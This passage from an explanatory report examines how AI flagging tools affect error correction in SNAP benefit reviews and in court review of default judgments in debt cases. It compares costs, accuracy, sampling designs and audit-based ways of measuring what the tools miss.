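The AI flags the typing error 80% of the time, and the reviewer then corrects it 80% of the time, so the chance of correction is 64%. In the combined design, the 20% of cases without a flag can go to ordinary review. In these cases, a check of earned income corrects the typing error half the time, which raises its overall chance of correction to 74%. A check of unearned income also has a 50% chance of finding the relative's money, so that error has a 10% chance of correction overall.

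The table assumes that reviewers have time to reach this household, that ordinary review covers both kinds of income, and that the AI raises no false flags on the case.

| Method | Typing error corrected | Unreported money corrected | Expected correction, of $250 | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags only | 64% | 0% | $64 | 4 |
| Ordinary checks only | 50% | 50% | $125 | 20 |
| Combined | 74% | 10% | $89 | 8 |
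| Combined, with ordinary checks of unflagged categories too | 74% | 50% | $149 | 16 |

If the caseworker had typed the wages correctly, the combined design would have had a 50% chance of finding the relative's money. The typing error cuts that chance to 10%, because a flag on one part of a case, even a false one, ends the search of the rest. The design in the last row avoids this problem but requires more reading.

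### How many states reach the target

The simulation covers 48 states and the District of Columbia, of which 27 start at or above 6%. Flags alone bring 19 of the 27 below the target, ordinary review in order of risk brings 25, and the combined design brings 26. The combined design falls short only in the District of Columbia, which needs to remove 57% of its error dollars and removes 55%. A version that also checks the unflagged categories of flagged cases brings the District below the target, but it costs more in most places.

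Checking only flagged files limits how much error a state can remove. A state at the national error rate of 10.62% has to remove 44% of its error dollars to reach the target. If the AI flags 80% of detectable errors, it and the reviewer together correct 64% of them, so at least 68% of the error dollars must be detectable. If the AI flags 60%, they correct 48%, and the detectable share has to be 91%. In Massachusetts, the error rate is still above the target after reviewers have checked every flagged file.

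Chohlas-Wood reran the simulation with other assumptions, changing one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Reach the target with flags alone | Reach it with the combined design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all detectable errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of real errors flagged | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct all real errors flagged | 21 | 27 |
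| Fewer kinds of error are detectable | 14 | 25 |
| More kinds are detectable, including unreported income | 27 | 27 |

Ordinary review limits the damage from a weak AI, but it does less to make up for weak reviewers, because cases whose flags they wrongly dismiss never reach it. At least when flags are used alone, which causes of error the AI can detect matters more than how reliably it detects them. This is awkward for states, because the list of detectable causes is a matter of judgement. It includes a broad category, "incomplete or incorrect information", in which some errors would leave no trace in the file.

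The study keeps the share of real flags fixed at 80%. If that share is q, reviewers spend 5 ÷ (0.8 × q) minutes per corrected error, or about 8 minutes at 80% and 31 at 20%. If one in four ordinary checks involves an error, ordinary review takes 80 minutes per correction, so reviewing flags would still take less time per correction even if most flags were false. But more false flags would also keep more cases out of ordinary review, and the simulation does not show how far that would lower the combined result.

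### How much cheaper the flags are

In the median of the 25 jurisdictions where both designs reach the target, ordinary review alone costs about seven times as much as the combined design. That ratio is less certain than the counts, because the simulation allows 20 minutes for work that may take much less. In one state, experienced caseworkers checked earned and unearned income together in under five minutes. Halving the time for ordinary checks cuts the ratio to 3.5, and raising their success rate from 50% to 80% instead cuts it to 2.8. The study did not test checks that were both faster and more successful, which might remove the advantage altogether.

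Two other choices make the target look easier to reach. The public audit records leave out ineligible households, so most states start with an error rate below their official one. The study uses hindsight to pick the best set of categories to check in each state.

### Tools already in use

The simulated system does not exist, but states have begun to use related ones. In Michigan, a tool reads cases line by line with staff before payments go out, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Blake reports that the tool made 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or about $8.60 a review. Nevada uses software that scores cases for risk. Its supplier reports that the software helped staff identify $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months. West Virginia expects the same software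 to be fully running by early 2027.

Both states' figures count what the tools found but not what they missed. Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool flags a correct case. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the state for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people writing in a second language, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Michigan has reason to be careful because an earlier system for unemployment benefits wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud.

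### When a sued debtor does not answer

A household with a wrong benefit can complain, but most defendants in debt lawsuits never appear. Only 6% respond in collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, according to Worledge and colleagues, whose experiment compared law students' reading with and without an AI assistant. A default judgment against the others can lead to money being taken from their wages. The court sends staff as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases a year, and its research attorneys have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen requirements.

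To see what this review misses, Worledge and colleagues had law students re-examine 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to debt buyers, firms that purchase unpaid debts. Three students read each case independently, taking 14 minutes on average, and the majority decided. In 4% of the cases, they found a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% asked for more than the original complaint allowed, and 32% had errors the creditor should have corrected before judgment. The researchers estimate that there are more than a thousand wrong judgments a year in Los Angeles. Only about eight cases in the sample had a defect that should have prevented judgment, so the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

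Ninety-two of the 188 came from a random draw of requests for judgment. The court had granted every one, including six with a defect that should have ended the claim.

### What the clerk sees

The assistant splits each of seven requirements into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. A requirement fails if any of its questions fails. Under each question, the screen shows "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", a short explanation and the passages it relies on. A link opens the original page with the passage highlighted, and the reader then chooses an answer.

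The software retrieves the pages that look relevant to the question, and a language model copies out the passages that bear on it. The software then searches the file for each passage and discards any it cannot find. The model writes its answer from the rest. This prevents invented quotations, though the model can still misread a real one.

The assistant flags a requirement when it finds too little evidence, so a page its search fails to retrieve tends to cause a false flag. In most of the filters described so far, a page the model never sees causes a miss. This assistant misses a defect when it mistakes something else in the file for the required evidence, such as the date of a statement for the date of a payment. The clerk can catch that by reading the quotation. Daily Journal's *Can AI reduce the work it creates* argues that a court should be able to see why a tool failed to flag an issue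 as well as why it flagged one. Showing the evidence for every "Satisfied" partly does this.

### Results on real filings

The table gives results from the experiment, in which each group made 204 case reviews. "Approving everything" is the accuracy someone would get by marking every case as satisfied without reading it.

| Requirement | Reviews with a defect | Accuracy of the assistant alone | Accuracy of approving everything | Defects caught by students with the assistant |
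|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within four years | 32 | 87% | 84% | 31 |
| Debtor's last known address | 19 | 89% | 91% | 12 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 93% | 91% | 17 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 94% | 93% | 12 |
| Every later owner of the debt | 6 | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| Contract or statement showing the debt | 0 | 96% | 100% | – |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 98% | 100% | – |

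Approving everything would be more accurate than the assistant on four of the seven requirements, even though it would let every defect through. Worledge and colleagues report precision and recall for the students but only accuracy for the assistant alone, so it is unclear how many of these 89 defects the assistant flagged on its own. A court that plans to rely on "Satisfied" for any requirement would need that number.

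The two kinds of mistake affect different people. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a request, the creditor has to answer the objection or file again, so it has good reason to tell the court about the mistake. If the reviewer wrongly accepts one, the debtor may pay a debt that is no longer legally enforceable, or pay too much, and probably isn't there to object. Any feedback the court gets will therefore push it towards accepting more requests.

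Students with the assistant caught 9 of the 11 defects that should end a claim, and those without it caught 8, too small a difference to mean much. The assisted group wrongly rejected about 17 valid cases on these grounds, compared with about 35 for the unassisted group. Most of the extra defects that the assisted group found were excessive amounts, so that gain would directly benefit debtors.

The researchers also replaced the defendants' names with names that readers tend to associate with a particular race and gender. The assistant's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The test covered only names, so addresses or spending patterns could still affect accuracy.

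According to the published averages, students took about 5.8 minutes per case on these seven requirements without the assistant and 4.3 with it. The court's attorneys already average four minutes per case, so the assistant is more likely to help them review more carefully in the same time than to save them time. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) gives larger figures, 53% fewer errors and 33% less time, but these are the best results for single requirements in an earlier draft, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*.

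The court does not yet use the assistant in its ordinary work. The Stanford team plans a year-long study there, which could show whether staff come to trust the assistant too much. Researchers will also run real-world trials of AI error checks in eviction cases with the same court, according to Stanford University (2026).

### Four ways to cover the unflagged cases

Suppose the court, with the assistant, passes 24,000 requests a year and 480 of them (2%) still have a defect that should have stopped the judgment. Half of the 480 are in the fifth of cases with the highest risk scores. A careful reading takes 14 minutes, as it did for the Stanford students, and staff time costs $40 an hour, as in the SNAP simulation. Suppose also, for now, that readers catch every defect in the cases they read.

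For the simple random sample, the margin of error on the total is the margin of error on the share of defective cases, calculated with the formula used for recall in the Mallinckrodt study, multiplied by 24,000. For a sample weighted towards risk, analysts estimate each group separately and add the results, as in Forrest's stratified sample. Without that step, the sample would greatly overstate the number of defective cases. The last column gives the chance that reviewers see at least one example of a new kind of defect that affects 120 low-risk cases.

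| Design | Staff hours and cost | Defects found, of 480 | Margin on the estimated total | Chance of meeting the new defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 600 | 140 ($5,600) | 12 | ±270 | 95% |
| 200 from the riskiest fifth, 400 from the rest | 140 ($5,600) | 15 | ±250 | 92% |
| 450 from the riskiest fifth, 150 from the rest | 140 ($5,600) | 24 | ±350 | 61% |
| Second model reads all, staff check its flags | 55 ($2,200) | 192 | No estimate | Depends on the model |
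| Staff read the riskiest tenth in full | 560 ($22,400) | 150 | No estimate | None |

In the fourth row, the second model is assumed to recognise 40% of the remaining defects and wrongly flag 2% of sound cases, so staff have 662 flags to check at five minutes each. In the fifth, the riskiest tenth is assumed to contain 150 of the defects. Real values could differ a good deal. The 40% is the most doubtful figure because models tend to make the same mistakes.

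Tilting the sample mildly towards high-risk cases finds slightly more defects than a plain random sample and gives slightly better precision. A strong tilt doubles the number found but leaves low-risk cases largely unchecked, and any fault that the risk score misses would be among them. The second model finds by far the most defects per hour, but its results don't measure how many defects both models miss. A court could run the second model and the plain random sample together in 195 hours a year, or about 23 seconds per request, and use the sample to check both models.

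Readers miss some defects. If they caught 8 in 11, as the unaided students did with serious defects, the random sample would put the total near 350 instead of 480. As in litigation, the people reading the sample should not know which cases the filter passed.

### What an audit already covers

SNAP has an advantage over the court because it already has a random audit. Every month, state auditors draw a sample of households receiving benefits, re-examine their files, interview the participants again and collect new information. These checks uncover unreported income. A second model reading the same documents would miss that income, as the first did, because the documents don't show it.

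A state that kept a record of every flag could use the audit to measure an AI filter at almost no cost, although the audit happens after payment and so prevents no errors by itself. Suppose reviewers correct 6,000 errors before payment in a caseload of 600,000, and auditors then find 60 errors in a sample of 1,200 paid cases. About 30,000 errors remain in the caseload, give or take 7,400, so the filter and reviewers together caught roughly one in six. The state could then look up the 60 errors in its record to see which ones the AI missed and which ones a reviewer dismissed.

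As Blake points out, the main error rate does not count eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away. The simulation does not include them either. A state could meet the 6% target while wrongful refusals increased. Checking for them requires a separate sample of refusals, read as closely as the auditors read the approvals.
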